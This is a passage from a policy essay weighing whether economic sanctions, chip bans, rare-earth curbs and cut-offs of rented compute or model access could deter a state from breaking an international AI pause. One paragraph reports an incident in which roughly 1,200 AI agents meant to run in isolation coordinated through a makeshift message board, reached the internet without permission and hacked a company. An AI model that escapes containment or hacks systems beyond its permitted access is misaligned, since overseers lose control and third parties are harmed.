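β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z.

Here β is how strongly using AI improves it, ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. If those rates were 0.15 and 0.20 a year, β and ρ would each need to be only a little above 0.17. So a lead could sustain itself even if AI didn't rapidly improve itself, at least until the leader ran short of hardware.

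The leader pulled away in about four in five of Sytsma's simulated races. That share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so it should not be read as an 80% probability. One input determines whether better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, and Sytsma drew it evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values produce an explosion. In the runs where an explosion occurred and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, reaching that gap took about ten years on average. A violator could stop worrying about an embargo with a much smaller advantage, so it might escape the penalties in far less than ten years.

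Sytsma also tested something close to keeping sanctions in place after decisive AI arrives. In these runs, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its hardware growth. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of the cases with an intelligence explosion, but in 68% of the cases without one. The 68% figure comes from only about 80 runs, but the results suggest that late sanctions could still do a lot if AI progress were gradual and very little if it were explosive.

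Rivals might also catch up. Forethought argues that one country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it had more than half of world output, because the others could trade with one another and grow faster together. The United States has about a quarter. But this argument assumes that every country has the same AI, and sanctioning countries that kept to the pause would not have the violator's. To use their economic weight, they would have to copy it or resume their own development, which would probably end the agreement.

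Copying might be hard. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would nearly stop once AI did all the research, because no humans would know the secrets and the AIs would be easy to keep quiet. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow the world, provided the rest of the world didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. So even this bold version of the quick case doesn't establish premise 4 against the toughest sanctions.

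The claim about leaks is also doubtful. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A violator might be no better than OpenAI at containing its AIs.

Whether the penalties would end also depends on what the senders expect. Patell and Guest note that a country's adversaries might think its decisive advantage would be temporary. Senders who thought so would have a reason to keep the embargo going until they caught up.

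### What AI's success in mathematics has changed

AI has now solved major open problems in mathematics, which is good evidence that it can keep working at a difficult research problem when the answer can be clearly checked. The philosopher Toby Ord objects, in an essay that Patel quotes, that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies don't need these abilities, since they mainly want to know which methods train better models.

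Patel's answer is fairly convincing for AI research, and it makes a quick software lead look more likely than it did a year ago. It probably does the same for coercion by cyberattack, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But the mathematics is almost no evidence of how long it takes to build a chip factory or persuade a foreign hospital to trust a violator's software.

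The economic effects have been much less dramatic. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive at work. They write that even inside AI companies, automated research has not raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

There are two explanations for this, with different implications for premise 4. One is that the models still lack important abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that missing learning abilities limit how productive current models are. Decisive AI would presumably have those abilities, so today's modest effects would be weak evidence of what happens after it arrives. The other explanation is that organisations are slow to change, and still would be after decisive AI arrived. Both are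 probably partly true. If companies became much more productive soon after models learned to pick up a job as a new employee does, the first explanation would look stronger, and so would the case for a quick escape.

### Turning the disagreement into a number

To judge a threat, an analyst needs to estimate how likely the penalties are to end, or stop mattering, soon after decisive AI arrives. "Soon" can mean within a year. On the Beijing estimate, that gives the violator two years after the software exists.

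Whether AI then improves itself very quickly affects every way of escaping, so it helps to begin there. Erdil told Patel the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years was 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo told Patel it was over 50%. Both estimates allow for the possibility that AI research won't be fully automated by then. The chance should be higher for a violator whose AI can already do the research, and 50% is a reasonable middle guess. The other figures are rough guesses too.

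| Chance of escape within a year of arrival | If AI improves itself very fast | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| By replacing imports or outgrowing the losses | 15% | 5% |
| By selling AI to enough of the senders | 20% | 10% |
| By coercing the senders | 25% | 5% |
| By any of these, if they succeed independently | 49% | 19% |
| By any of these, if they overlap completely | 25% | 10% |

An analyst can't add up the first three rows, because the same violator might succeed in more than one way. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail. With very fast improvement, that is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75), or 49%. But they probably aren't independent, since an AI good enough to frighten the senders would also be good at designing factories. If they overlap completely, the other two work only when the most likely one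 does, so the chance that at least one works is the chance that the most likely one works.

Weighting the two columns equally gives 34% with independence and about 18% with complete overlap. The midpoint is about 26%.

Someone persuaded by the quick case might put the chance of very fast improvement at 80%, with a 70% chance of escape if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, which gives a 60% chance of escape overall. Someone persuaded by the slow case might use 20%, 25% and 10%, which gives 13%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether AI can keep improving itself on the chips the violator already has, and whether the senders would give in to cyberattacks. More evidence on how long factories take to build would change the answer much less, because few factories would be ready within the two years.

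The one-in-four chance of a quick escape is the analyst's estimate, and the violator's may be higher. The earlier estimate for Beijing implied that 57% of governments tempted to break a pause would expect very fast improvement. If those governments put their chance of a quick escape at 60% and the others put theirs at 13%, the average is about 40%.

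## Working out whether the threat deters

A violator that sees a 40% chance of a quick escape thinks it will probably still be under sanctions after it has decisive AI. It may break the agreement anyway if it considers the AI worth the losses. To judge whether it will, an analyst has to measure the gain and the losses on the same scale.

### The violator's calculation

A government that compares expected gains with expected losses will break the agreement if

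p × G > K₁ + (1 − s) × K₂.

Here G is the value of reaching the threshold, and p is the chance of reaching it. K₁ is the economic cost before that point, K₂ is the further cost if the penalties continue afterwards, and s is the chance that the penalties end when the threshold is reached. Every term is the violator's own estimate, and it helps to express G, K₁ and K₂ as percentages of one year's GDP.

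The chance of success affects both sides, since AI can end the penalties only if the project succeeds. If a government gives its project a 50% chance of success and thinks success would bring a 40% chance of escaping the penalties, it should use 20% for s.

K₁ depends on how fast the damage builds up. Suppose the sanctions start D years after the violation begins, and the yearly loss then rises from zero towards C, getting about 63% of the way there in two years. If the AI arrives after T years, the losses until then add up to

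K₁ = C × [(T − D) − 2(1 − e^(−(T − D)/2))].

The first part, C × (T − D), is what the violator would lose if the full damage came at once. The second part is what it saves because the damage comes gradually.

With a delay of half a year, which suits a violation that others discover quickly, and an eventual loss of 5% of GDP a year, the violator loses about 1.1% of GDP in the first year of sanctions and 2.6% in the second. These losses are close to the averages that Gutmann and colleagues found. K₁ is 2.2% of one year's GDP if the violator expects its AI after two years, and 37.6% if it expects its AI after ten. The longer wait costs about 17 times as much, though it is only five times as long, because losses are smallest in the first years of sanctions.

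For K₂, if the senders kept the sanctions in place for ten years after the AI arrived, a violator whose AI arrived after two years would lose another 45.3%.

| Expected arrival | Cost before arrival (total if s = 1) | Expected total if s = 0.5 | Total if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 21.4% | 42.6% |
| 2 years | 2.2% | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| 5 years | 13.6% | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| 10 years | 37.6% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

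On short timelines, sanctions cost a violator little before arrival. The violator in the two-year row would hardly notice 2.2%. But its expected total cost is more than ten times as high if it sees an even chance that the penalties will continue after arrival. People who say that sanctions are too slow to matter are usually thinking of the costs before arrival.

With short timelines, senders therefore gain little by making sanctions harsher or starting them sooner. Suppose the violator expects its AI in two years and is certain that the AI will end the penalties. Doubling the harshness of the sanctions adds 2.2 points to its expected cost, and starting them on the first day instead of after six months adds 1.5. Persuading it that the penalties have a 5% chance of outlasting its success adds 2.3. But if the violator expects to wait ten years, the sanctions cost it a great deal even if it is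 sure the AI will end them.

G is the hardest term to estimate, so it is easier to calculate the break-even gain, which is the expected cost divided by the chance of success. With p at 50% and s at 20%, the violator expects to lose 38.5% of a year's GDP, so the break-even gain is about 77% of a year's GDP. The violator would go ahead if it thought decisive AI was worth more than that, or about nine months of national income.

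That break-even gain is not high. If AI agents added 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, as in RAND's simulations, the extra income over ten years would be worth about 235% of one year's GDP. Some of that growth would come from AI that the agreement allows. Even so, a government hoping for half of it would be hard to deter with a loss of 5% a year, even leaving aside military power. An embargo that eventually cost 20% a year would raise the break-even gain to about 308%. Harsh sanctions can therefore make a large difference, but mainly through the losses the violator expects after arrival.

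GDP is also only a rough guide to what leaders care about. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk point out that rulers may value the same economic cost very differently, and that a despot who might lose his job over sanctions may care mostly about the present. If the leaders feel only half of the country's losses, the senders need sanctions twice as harsh for the same effect. A government that discounts the future at 10% a year would count K₂ as about 23% instead of 45%, but it should also discount the benefits of AI that come after arrival, so impatience has a smaller effect than the drop in K₂ alone would imply.

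The violator should count only the losses that it could avoid by keeping the agreement. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that governments often overlook this condition. A threat gives a state no reason to hold back if it expects punishment either way. Miller thinks that the United States has badly damaged its own credibility here. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 deal, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. (North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme.)

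This matters for AI because export controls on chips already exist, and China might expect them to continue whatever it does. If a violator thinks it has a 40% chance of facing equally harsh sanctions even without a violation, an expected cost of 24.9% deters it only as much as one of 14.9% would.

### Why outlasting the violator may not work

The calculation so far treats breaking the agreement as a single decision. In practice the violator can reconsider every month, and the senders may hope it will give in once it sees they are serious.

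Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's model, in which the target adapts its economy while it learns that the senders are serious, shows when this hope is reasonable. In a simplified form, which leaves out the income a country earns by specialising for export, the target complies after t periods of sanctions if

πₜ × (P + q × δᵗ × A) ≥ B.

B is the target's gain per period from the forbidden conduct. P is again the lasting loss per period, and A is the temporary loss (called D before), which shrinks by the factor δ each period. The discount factor q turns that shrinking loss into a constant one of equal value. πₜ is the probability the target now assigns to facing sanctions in the next period.

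As t grows, πₜ approaches 1 and the temporary loss disappears, leaving only P and B to compare. This comparison gives the sufficient condition for eventual compliance.

In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's numerical example, the gain is 1 in each period, the lasting and temporary losses are both 1.5, and the target starts out thinking sanctions are 50% likely. It complies after five periods, when its estimate has risen to 63%. If it had started at 59%, the threat alone would have been enough. But if the lasting loss is 0.9, slightly less than the gain, the target never complies, however long the sanctions last.

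The condition assumes that the senders can keep imposing sanctions for as long as the misconduct goes on. A violator that expects decisive AI to end the penalties does not believe this. Suppose each period in the example is a year, and the target expects to face sanctions for two years but to enjoy the gain for twelve. Even if it is certain that the senders will act, it expects to lose 5.7 in total and gain 12, so it has no reason to comply, although the lasting loss in each year of sanctions is well above the yearly gain.

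The AI case is harder still, because most of the gain comes at the end. In the two-year example, the violator starts out facing losses of 2.2% of GDP before arrival. After a year, 1.9% is still to come, and after 18 months only 1.2%, because fewer months remain even though the sanctions do more damage in each one. A violator that was willing to start should therefore be more willing to continue, unless its project runs into trouble or it changes its mind about what will happen after arrival.

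A violator might not learn much from an embargo about whether the senders would dare to punish it once it has decisive AI. Each month of sanctions is mainly evidence that they will punish a violator that doesn't yet have it. Past sanctions also give a violator some reason to hope that senders will tire of the effort. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk note that about one in three ineffective sanctions in Hufbauer's data lasted a year or less, even though the target hadn't changed its behaviour.

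### Whether threats work better than sanctions

A far-sighted government might not need to learn anything from sanctions, because it can work out the consequences before it acts. In *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz argue that if a target knows whether the sender will act, how much the sanctions would hurt and whether yielding would end them, it either gives in to the threat or never gives in, because imposing the sanctions tells it nothing new.

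On this view, imposed sanctions work only if the target has misjudged one of those things and then discovers its mistake. Hovi and colleagues give a case of each kind of mistake, and the targets differed greatly in how long they took to discover theirs.

In 1933 the Soviet Union put a group of British citizens on trial in Moscow despite a British threat to restrict trade, and imprisoned two of them. Britain imposed a broad embargo a week later. Talks had begun by June, and the Soviet government, which had probably thought the threat was empty, released the prisoners shortly afterwards.

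White-ruled Rhodesia expected the sanctions of 1965 to fade quickly. Its prime minister accepted the principle of majority rule only in 1976, after years of guerrilla war, and historians still disagree about how much the sanctions contributed. Libya apparently believed that even if it handed over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, the United States would block any lifting of UN sanctions. It gave the men up for trial only years later, after the Security Council promised in a resolution to suspend the sanctions.

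An AI violator with a two-year timeline could correct the Soviet kind of mistake in time, because it would see within weeks of the first measures that the senders meant what they said. But it might not learn how much the sanctions hurt, or whether it could trust a promise of relief, until after it had built its AI. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and Hovi and colleagues offer them only as illustrations. Still, the cases suggest that senders should make both the harm and the terms of relief clear before anyone breaks the agreement.

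The argument also implies that threats should succeed more often than sanctions, since the targets that are easiest to persuade give in early. The data seem to support this. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only made a threat and 845 in which it imposed sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 262 of the threat-only cases (46%) succeeded, compared with 314 of the cases with sanctions (37%).

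The 46% is misleading because it leaves out most of the threats that failed. When a target ignored a threat and the sender then imposed sanctions, the case counts only as imposed sanctions. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of the data, in which 332 of the 510 cases of imposed sanctions had begun with a threat. If the proportion is the same in the larger dataset, senders made about 1,117 threats, and only 23% of them succeeded. Threats still account for 45% of successes, without anyone bearing the cost of sanctions. But the data don't show that a given threat is more likely to work than a given sanction.

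They are also a poor guide to deterrence under a treaty. Some laws threaten every state with sanctions for, say, testing a nuclear weapon, though many states would never have done so. Morgan and colleagues leave those states out, because counting them all as successes would vastly overstate how well threats work. The threat in an AI agreement would also apply to every state, so most of its successes would never appear in such a dataset. The cases that do appear are often minor by comparison. Nearly half are trade disputes, and 71 are American threats connected with the founding of the International Criminal Court.

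Nuclear weapons provide closer evidence. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. It concludes that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The states that depended most on the United States held back because they had the most to lose. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes, which had little to fear from sanctions, went ahead. Anyone who looked only at the sanctions actually imposed would therefore conclude that the policy had failed.

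This is probably the best evidence that a threat of slow penalties can deter a dangerous programme, but it has two limits here. First, states such as South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for military protection, so they risked losing more than trade. Second, these states, like Iran, could not expect a bomb to end the sanctions. They therefore resembled a violator with s close to zero, which faces a cost of 47.5% in the two-year example rather than 2.2%.

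If AI followed the same pattern, the threat would deter most countries that depend heavily on trade with the senders. The United States and China depend less on any one partner, and they are also the countries most able to reach the threshold. The threat could therefore succeed in most cases and still fail against the two states it is most important to deter.

The size of the expected cost seems to matter for both threats and imposed sanctions, as the calculation assumes. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that researchers had linked to success and ran 262,143 regressions, one for every possible combination. This guards against results that appear only when a researcher happens to include the right variables. Two factors, heavy costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions, were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions. The cost to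 the sender had no consistent effect.

Threats also succeeded more often when they concerned serious issues, such as weapons proliferation, which is encouraging for an AI agreement. But when Bapat and colleagues analysed threats and imposed sanctions together, serious issues tended to be associated with failure. Their data also include how heavy the costs were but not when the target expected them, so they can't show how a government reacts when it thinks it will escape before the worst of the damage.

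### Trying for two years and then stopping

Uncertainty about the arrival date at first seems to help the senders. Suppose the violator thinks its AI has a three-in-four chance of taking two years and a one-in-four chance of taking ten. Even if the violator is certain to escape once the AI arrives, its expected cost rises about fivefold, from 2.2% of GDP to 11.1%, because a ten-year wait is so expensive.

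But the violator doesn't have to wait ten years. It can start the project, see how far it gets in two years, and return to the agreement if the AI is still a long way off, so it endures many years of sanctions only if it chooses to.

States have done this on a smaller scale. Hovi and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush's government, which protected American steelmakers although it could have foreseen that the World Trade Organization would rule against it. The government kept the measures until the organisation had authorised the European Union to retaliate, then dropped them. By then it had already gained the political benefit in steelmaking states.

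In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's model, even a target that has already decided to comply continues its misconduct until the sanctions take effect, because the misconduct carries no penalty before then. Announcing the sanctions earlier gives the target time to adjust its economy, which makes it less likely to comply and doesn't make it comply any sooner.

Suppose a violator thinks it has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold after two years. If it succeeds, it has a 40% chance of escaping the penalties at once and a 60% chance of facing ten more years of them. The table shows how much the option to stop is worth by comparing what the violator might expect to happen if it fails. The losses before the two-year mark are the same in every row.

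| What happens if the AI has not arrived after two years | Expected cost | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|
| The violator carries on for ten more years without success | 42.1% | 140% |
| It stops, the senders lift the sanctions and income recovers at once | 10.4% | 35% |
| It stops, and income recovers as gradually as it fell | 14.1% | 47% |
| It stops, and income stays down for three years before recovering | 15.9% | 53% |
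| It stops, but the senders keep the sanctions for five more years | 24.8% | 83% |

If stopping restores everything, the option to stop reduces the expected cost by three quarters. A government that would never commit to a twelve-year struggle might well take a two-year gamble. An analyst who asks only whether the violator could endure a long embargo will therefore overestimate how well the threat deters.

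A violator has more to lose from the gamble if the damage lasts, and the evidence on how long it lasts is mixed. The Bundesbank's *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (2026), based on research by Kwon and colleagues, reports that after sanctions of six years or less, trade typically returned to its earlier level and sometimes exceeded it. After longer sanctions, there was little sign of a full recovery. A violator that stopped after two years could therefore probably expect to get its customers back.

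Its income might take longer to recover. Gutmann and colleagues found no recovery in the first three years after senders lifted sanctions, and the fourth row of the table is based on that finding. Both findings could be true if customers return sooner than foreign investors do. But the growth figures are averages over sanctions of many lengths, so they may exaggerate the lasting damage from a two-year episode. The third and fourth rows are reasonable guesses, and in both the gamble costs much less than a long struggle.

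The senders could increase the total penalty by refusing to lift the sanctions promptly, as in the last row. That would help to deter a government that hadn't started, but it would also give a government that had started and was having second thoughts less reason to stop. At the two-year mark, such a government would face years of penalties whether it stopped or not, and might decide to finish the project. Miller recommends prompt and meaningful relief for this kind of reason. When a violator is close to the threshold, getting it to stop is probably worth more than punishing it to deter others.

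The table also assumes that a violator that stops has gained nothing. Hovi and colleagues assume this too in their model, where yielding restores the original situation. That is unlikely in AI. After two years the violator would have trained researchers, experimental results and perhaps partly finished models, and it could hide copies of much of this. If it tried again later, it would start closer to the threshold, expect a shorter wait and face a smaller K₁. It might reach the threshold in two or three such attempts without enduring more than a couple of years of sanctions at a time.

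## Choosing economic penalties that act sooner

A government that plans to try to build the AI for two years and then stop has less reason to start if a penalty would hurt it within weeks or delay the AI past those two years. Few penalties do both. Freezing a country's foreign assets hurts quickly but leaves its data centres running. A ban on chip exports hardly affects living standards, but it may add years to the AI project.

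Slowing a violator's AI project can strengthen the threat more than hurting its economy sooner. In the earlier example of a violator that expects its AI in two years and is sure the AI will end the penalties, starting the sanctions six months sooner adds 1.5% of a year's GDP to the expected cost. Delaying the AI by 18 months adds 5%, because the sanctions have longer to work.

The table compares penalties by how soon they have an effect once the order is in force. The times are approximate, and the evidence for them follows.

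| Penalty | First effect | What it mainly affects | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing assets and banning payments | Days | The whole economy | Moving money beforehand |
| Cutting off critical materials | Five to nine weeks | Particular factories | Stockpiles, other suppliers |
| Cutting off access to AI models | Hours | Research that uses foreign models | The violator's own models, or ones it can download |
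| Cutting off rented computing power | Hours to months | The AI project | Chips at home |
| Banning advanced chips | Months to years | Growth of the AI project | Installed chips, stockpiles, smuggling |
| Banning advanced memory | Months, once stocks run out | Home production of AI chips | Stockpiles, local memory makers |
| Ending service of chipmaking machines | Months | Home production of AI chips | Spare parts, local engineers |

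One government can order some of the faster penalties alone, which can reduce the time spent deciding from months to days. But a faster penalty doesn't help the senders detect a violation or agree on who is responsible.

### Money and materials

Asset freezes can disrupt a whole economy within days, as they did in Russia in 2022, but a government that saw this happen can move its reserves before it breaks an agreement. A freeze may also barely affect the AI project, since the state can pay its researchers and power stations in its own currency.

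China's rare-earth rules of 2025 show how quickly a shortage of materials can stop a factory. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals, including two that carmakers need for high-performance magnets.

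Ford idled its Chicago car plant for a week in May. Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that on 7 May, less than five weeks after China's rare-earth export rules began, a congressman blamed the stoppage on a shortage of critical minerals for brakes. It also reports that Ford expected to restart by 19 May. Ford said it had brought forward a week of planned downtime, so it lost less output than a week's closure suggests. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift on 26 May, in the eighth week. NDTV's *Suzuki Motor Halts Swift Production Amid China's Rare Earth Curb* (2025) attributes this to the rules, citing two unnamed sources. By 4 June, in the ninth week, several European plants and production lines had shut, according to *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European* (2025) by CLEPA, the car suppliers' association.

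China did all this without banning anything. European suppliers had filed hundreds of licence applications, and China appeared to have approved about a quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that Ford's chief executive was still calling the supply "day to day" in mid-June.

The rules worked quickly because carmakers keep small stocks. A company with a year's supply of magnets could have waited a year, and many companies will want that much after a scare like this. CLEPA expected continued disruption to push European firms towards other suppliers and motors without rare earths. The same penalty would therefore probably act more slowly the second time.

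A week's stoppage at one car plant is also far too small to show up in GDP. Its political effect can still be large, because the plant has workers and a representative in Congress, who will complain long before economists can measure the damage.

If the United States were the violator, China could restrict exports of materials to it. China's April 2025 export licensing is still in force. China suspended a much wider set of controls that it had announced that October, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, though American military users still can't buy them (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). These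 controls would hit carmakers and arms manufacturers first, while an AI project with finished data centres could carry on for much longer.

### Why chip bans take so long

A ban on selling chips doesn't switch off the chips a country already has, and American officials haven't always tried to stop those chips from being used. In guidance to exporters in 2026, they said that legitimate data centres didn't have to stop using or servicing advanced chips because of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

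Suppose a violator's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity it uses for AI) doubles every six months, and all of the growth comes from imported chips. The senders then stop all exports. After t years, the violator's compute as a share of what it would otherwise have had is

1 ÷ 4ᵗ.

That is half after six months, a quarter after one year and a sixteenth after two years. The violator hasn't lost any chips, and its researchers would not notice any change on the first day.

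To see how much this delays the AI, suppose the project needs a fixed total amount of computation. With compute growing, the amount it can do in T years is

(4ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 4,

measured in years of work by the chips it had at the start. A project that would take two years with growing imports therefore needs 10.8 years of work by the original chips, and would take that long if the ban began on the first day. Better software would shorten the wait. The last column of the table assumes that software improves enough each year to get twice as much out of the same chips.

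| Chip imports stop | Total time, software unchanged | Total time, software twice as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 years | 2 years |
| After 18 months | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| After 1 year | 3.2 years | 2.7 years |
| After 6 months | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| On the first day | 10.8 years | 4.5 years |

A chip ban that begins within six months adds at least a year and a half to the project. One that begins after 18 months adds two or three months, because the violator already has eight times the compute it started with. In the hypothetical case of a secret violation, sanctions take an average of 18 months to begin, so a chip ban may work well against a state that openly leaves an agreement but very poorly against one that hides its violation well.

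Stockpiling chips weakens the ban further. If the violator began with four times as many chips, it would finish in 2.7 years instead of 10.8 under a first-day ban, even with no improvement in software. Very fast software progress, which people who expect an intelligence explosion predict, would have a similar effect. But these figures hold only if a small number of chips running for a long time can replace a large number running briefly. If the project needs one enormous training run, the ban might stop it altogether.

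### Four years of American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. For about a year afterwards, Nvidia sold Chinese customers modified chips that stayed just inside the limits. Chinese companies also bought chips and machines ahead of restrictions they expected. In late 2023 the US government tightened the chip limits, restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and refined its limits on American help for advanced Chinese chip factories. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised these changes at the time.

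Some later gaps came from policy changes. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme inherited from the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reports that this may have let Chinese companies get advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, did not issue guidance on this until a year later, when it said the licence requirement had existed since 2023.

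In January 2026 the United States went further and relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials who had been expected to refuse licences for China would now consider each application. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that by the time Nvidia could sell the H200 there, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told the agency that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. So the ban gave Chinese chipmakers customers that Nvidia did not win back when the ban was relaxed.

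Smuggling and weak enforcement also continued. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes reports that the department had stalled the blacklisting for months.

Even so, the gap in compute is large. The United States probably now has roughly six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, since Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that strict enforcement would widen the gap from six times to 12 times in 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee (Cottier, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

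If compute doubles every six months, a sixfold gap equals 15 to 16 months of growth. Yet most of the experts VandeHei interviewed put China's best models only about half a year behind. Chinese companies can read published research, copy methods and train their models on the output of American ones, so their models trail by less time than their compute does. As Washington tightened its controls in November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The extra three months would raise the earlier estimate for Beijing from 38 months to 41.

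The controls also don't account for the whole gap, because American companies spend far more on AI. Four years of restrictions with exceptions, reversals and smuggling are a poor test of what a complete ban would do, though they may be a good guide to how governments behave when a ban costs their own companies money.

### A violator with its own factories

The penalty in this example works less well if the violator makes some of its own chips. Suppose domestic factories supply a fifth of the growth. Without the penalty, compute would have risen from 1 to 4 in a year, an increase of 3. The violator still gets a fifth of that increase, or 0.6, so it ends the year with 1.6. That is 40% of what it would have had, instead of 25%. If domestic factories supply half the growth, it ends with 62.5%.

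China is somewhere in this range, but exactly where is hard to determine. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese-designed chips passed half of the domestic market in 2026, but that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. That market has lost much of its foreign supply, so half of it may not be very much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

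Over several years, the effect of a chip ban depends mostly on how fast these factories grow. With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects the American lead in 2030 to be 17-fold if Chinese chip production expands slowly, but only fivefold if it expands quickly. Senders facing such a violator therefore have to restrict what the factories need.

One of those needs is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough for AI work. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had spent months stockpiling it.

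Another penalty is to stop servicing chipmaking machines, which need spare parts, adjustments and engineers who know them well. In October 2022 American equipment makers began withdrawing staff from advanced Chinese factories within days of the new rules, but the factories didn't close. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so even if a machine broke down soon after the engineers left, several months would pass before data centres received fewer chips. Ending service is slower than banning chip sales, but it affects chips the violator would have made for itself.

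*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments could enforce a ban with tools such as export controls and sanctions, because advanced AI chips depend on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. If China were the violator, all three companies would be on the side imposing the penalties. If the United States were the violator, Nvidia would be on the violator's side, and Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country they rely on for protection.

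The violator may also control things the senders need. Kilcrease argues that the overall balance of economic power matters more than any single bottleneck, and the rare-earth case supports this. If the senders banned chips and China stopped rare-earth exports on the same day, car plants in the sending countries could stop after five weeks, when the violator would still have nearly 90% of the compute it would have had without the ban. The senders might then abandon the ban before it had done anything useful. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May and lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. Rhodium Group gives fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason to expect that Washington won't commit fully to strict controls.

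Governments that want to threaten China with a chip ban should therefore stockpile rare-earth magnets first. A year's supply would give the ban a year to work.

### Rented chips and access to AI models

A company that rents out computing power instead of selling the chips can later cut off access. Suppose a violator rents 40% of its compute from data centres in the sending countries. Cutting off the rented compute leaves the violator with 60% of its total on the first day. In the example with compute doubling every six months, a ban on chip imports would take more than four months to have the same effect.

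The legal side has been much slower. Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries for four years after the first export controls. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop them from getting round the controls this way. It took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That gives them until 17 February 2027. The rule applies only above a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips in one data centre or a linked group.

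Renting computing power to a potential violator gives the senders a faster penalty but also strengthens their rival. Rhodium Group considers a policy that would channel Chinese demand through large American cloud companies. China would then depend on computing power that Washington could switch off, but the American lead in compute would shrink from sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. A careful violator would keep its forbidden project on its own chips and use the rented ones for ordinary business. After a cut-off, it would have to choose which of the two to slow down.

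Access to AI models can end even faster. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US export-control order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

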